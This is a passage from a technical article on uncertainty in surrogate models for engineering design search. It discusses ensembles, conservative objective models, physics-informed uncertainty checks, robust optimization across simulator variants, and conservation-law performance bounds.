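With five surrogates and a correlation of 0.8, the average prediction has a typical error of 0.92σ, only slightly less than a single surrogate's σ. Using 100 surrogates reduces this only to 0.90σ. The five surrogates typically differ from their average by just 0.4σ, so their spread makes the average look more than twice as accurate as it is.

No calculation on the predictions alone can reveal an error that all the surrogates share. If five surrogates all predict that a bracket can carry 130 kilonewtons, its true limit may be 130, or it may be only 100. The predictions are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence can tell the cases apart.

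The networks in an ensemble can share errors that come from their design as well as their data. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), which tests surrogates for particle physics calculations, finds a bias that an ensemble can't remove. Only more flexible networks reduced it significantly.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested three kinds of uncertainty estimate on car aerodynamics. All three generally gave higher uncertainty where the errors were larger. One surrogate, which combined a neural network with a Gaussian process, was trained only on cars with sloping backs. It correctly gave higher uncertainty at the rear of other body styles, especially estate cars. The Gaussian process compares each new input with the training data, but it gives no warning if the network represents an unfamiliar shape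 in the same way as a familiar one.

### Training a surrogate to be pessimistic

Conservative objective models build the caution into a single surrogate. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, designed them for searches that must rely on existing data. During training, an optimizer starts from known designs and takes 50 steps towards higher predicted scores. The training then minimizes

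squared error on known designs / 2 + α × (average prediction for the optimizer's designs − average prediction for known designs)

The second part lowers the surrogate's predictions for designs that an optimizer would find, without letting it predict low scores for every design. The real search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best known design, so it stays roughly where training has lowered the predictions.

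Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their surrogate doesn't overrate designs close to the data. Their method did best on four of seven tasks, which included proteins, superconductors and robot bodies. The method can detect a false peak that the optimizer would climb from a known design, but not errors in the training data. If a simulator that doesn't model buckling supplied all the training scores, the surrogate would learn to overrate thin struts.

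### Using physics to measure uncertainty

In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) estimate a surrogate's uncertainty from how far its predictions violate a physical law. They designed frequency-selective surfaces, which are repeating metal patterns that block some radio frequencies and let others through. Each pattern is an 18-by-18 grid of pixels, but symmetry leaves only 45 pixels to choose, which gives about 35 trillion possible designs. They trained the surrogate on only 10,000 of these, which took about two months to simulate.

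The surrogate predicts how much of a wave the surface transmits, T, and reflects, R. Both are complex numbers, which record the wave's timing as well as its strength. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, so the real parts must satisfy T = 1 + R and the imaginary parts must be equal. The uncertainty is the total violation:

|Re(T) − Re(R) − 1| + |Im(T) − Im(R)|

If the surrogate predicts real parts of 0.30 for T and −0.60 for R, the first term is 0.10. On 1,000 test designs, this measure had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with the surrogate's errors. Disagreement among ten surrogates correlated with the errors about as well, but this measure needs only one surrogate.

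The search had two tasks, a surface that blocks a band between 20 and 30 gigahertz and one that lets a band through. A run succeeded if a full solver found that its best design was within 0.1 of the target on average. The table gives the results of 100 runs per method:

| Search method | Success, blocking | Success, passing | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only, with all candidates drawn towards one favourite | 10% | 0% | 35 |
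| Surrogate only, with no shared favourite | 28% | 99% | 36 |
| Physics-informed uncertainty, no solver checks during the search | 23% | 96% | 108 |
| Physics-informed uncertainty with solver checks | 45% | 100% | 158 |
| Ensemble uncertainty with solver checks | 52% | 100% | 444 |
| Solver for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 |

The methods with solver checks ran the solver on one candidate per round and moved the others towards designs that had done well. After two rounds without progress, they moved candidates towards uncertain designs instead, using uncertainty to guide exploration rather than penalizing it.

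The results support solver checks more clearly than the uncertainty measure. On the passing task, nearly all the gain came from removing the shared favourite, because one overrated design had attracted the whole search. On the blocking task, the uncertainty measure didn't help until Xue and colleagues added solver checks, and they didn't test the checks without the measure.

Restarting the simpler, surrogate-only search might work as well. If two runs did not tend towards the same design, at least one would succeed on the blocking task about 48% of the time. Solver checks seem to add about 50 seconds to a run, so the two runs and their checks would take about 170 seconds, close to the 158 seconds for one run with physics-informed uncertainty.

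The measure detects wrong predictions only when they contradict the law. If the true real parts are 0.90 and −0.10, a prediction of 0.30 and −0.70 is badly wrong but still obeys the law. Xue and colleagues suggest using other laws in the same way, such as conservation of mass in predictions of fluid flow.

### Varying the simulator or replacing it

Robust optimization looks for designs that score well under many slightly different conditions. The 2018 survey gives a typical objective, a weighted sum of the average performance and its standard deviation. Domain randomization, which helped OpenAI's robot hand, applies a similar idea to controllers. Engineers can vary the mesh and the solver settings as well as physical inputs such as airspeed.

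A search can penalize designs whose scores vary between versions of a simulator by subtracting one standard deviation from each design's average score. Suppose a wing with a sharp ridge has lift-to-drag ratios of 32, 27 and 26 on three different meshes, and a smoother wing has ratios of 28, 27.5 and 28. The ridged wing has the higher average, 28.3 against 27.8, but after the subtraction it scores 25.1 and the smoother wing scores 27.5, so the search picks the smoother wing. The penalty lowers scores that depend on one favorable mesh, but it doesn't correct errors that every version contains, such as the false stiffness of checkerboard layouts, which persists on finer meshes of the same element type. Flynn's risk-averse scores for genetic circuits usually failed to help for a similar reason, since every version of the model left out cell growth.

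Testing every candidate on ten versions of a simulator takes ten times the computation. Engineers can reduce the computation by testing only the finalists on all ten versions, but designs that exploit simulation error may already have displaced better ones.

A simulator written by another team can catch a programming bug that would affect every version of the first. Re-scoring with a better reference was the best remedy in Flynn's tests, but a second simulator can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the first, as long as its errors are different. If two programs each badly overrated 1% of designs, and their errors were independent, both would overrate only one design in 10,000. Real programs often share equations and inputs, so the share that both overrate could be much closer to 1%. For example, the NASA and German flow programs that agreed with each other all used the same turbulence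 model.

Afrin and Shihab give another reason to use a second reference. With only one reference, its random error can't be distinguished from an error that all the surrogates share. Two references with independent errors make it possible to separate the two kinds of error, and they recommend choosing references that work in different ways. For a wing, a flow solver and a wind tunnel would be a better pair than two flow solvers.

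The second simulator should score only the finalists. If a search uses it in every round, the optimizer can start to exploit its errors too.

### Bounds from conservation laws

Conservation of power limits the performance of devices that control light, much as Liouville's theorem limits neutron beams. *Bounds as blueprints* (2025) explains how researchers calculate these limits. They search over electromagnetic fields instead of device shapes, requiring only that the fields conserve power. They then loosen the constraints so that a computer can reliably find the optimum. Every real device satisfies the looser constraints, so none can perform better than this optimum.

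These limits are often close to the performance of the best known designs. If the limit for a device is 80% efficiency and a trusted reference puts the current design at 76%, further search can gain at most 4 percentage points. Like the neutron ceiling, the limit reveals an error only when a score exceeds it, so a score of 79% for a device that really achieves 60% would go undetected.

Some bounds are too loose to expose any simulation errors. *Fundamental Limits of Nanophotonic Design* (2023) notes that its simplest formulas give an infinite limit for materials that absorb no light. Requiring conservation of power in each small region, as well as overall, fixes this but takes much more computation. In *Computational bounds to light-matter interactions via local conservation laws* (2020), the method needed too much computation for structures much larger than a wavelength and didn't cover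 materials whose response changes with the light's intensity.

### Does caution reject real improvements?

A cautious search can reject a breakthrough because it looks like a simulation error. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that too high an α keeps the optimizer from leaving the known designs. Trust regions are less prone to this because they grow when the fast simulator predicts well, and they don't shrink when a design turns out better than predicted. But a trust-region search moves in small steps from one starting point, so it can miss a better design that lies beyond a stretch of worse ones.

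How cautious to be in choosing a design depends on whether anyone can still test it. In the earlier example of shrinkage, an unusual bracket had a higher score than a conventional one but a lower corrected estimate. Under the same assumptions, the unusual bracket has about a 5% chance of being the stronger one. If the engineer has to build one without further tests, the conventional bracket is clearly the better choice. If a load test costs little compared with the value of a stronger bracket, it makes sense to test both, since the engineer loses only the price of the test if the unusual one fails.
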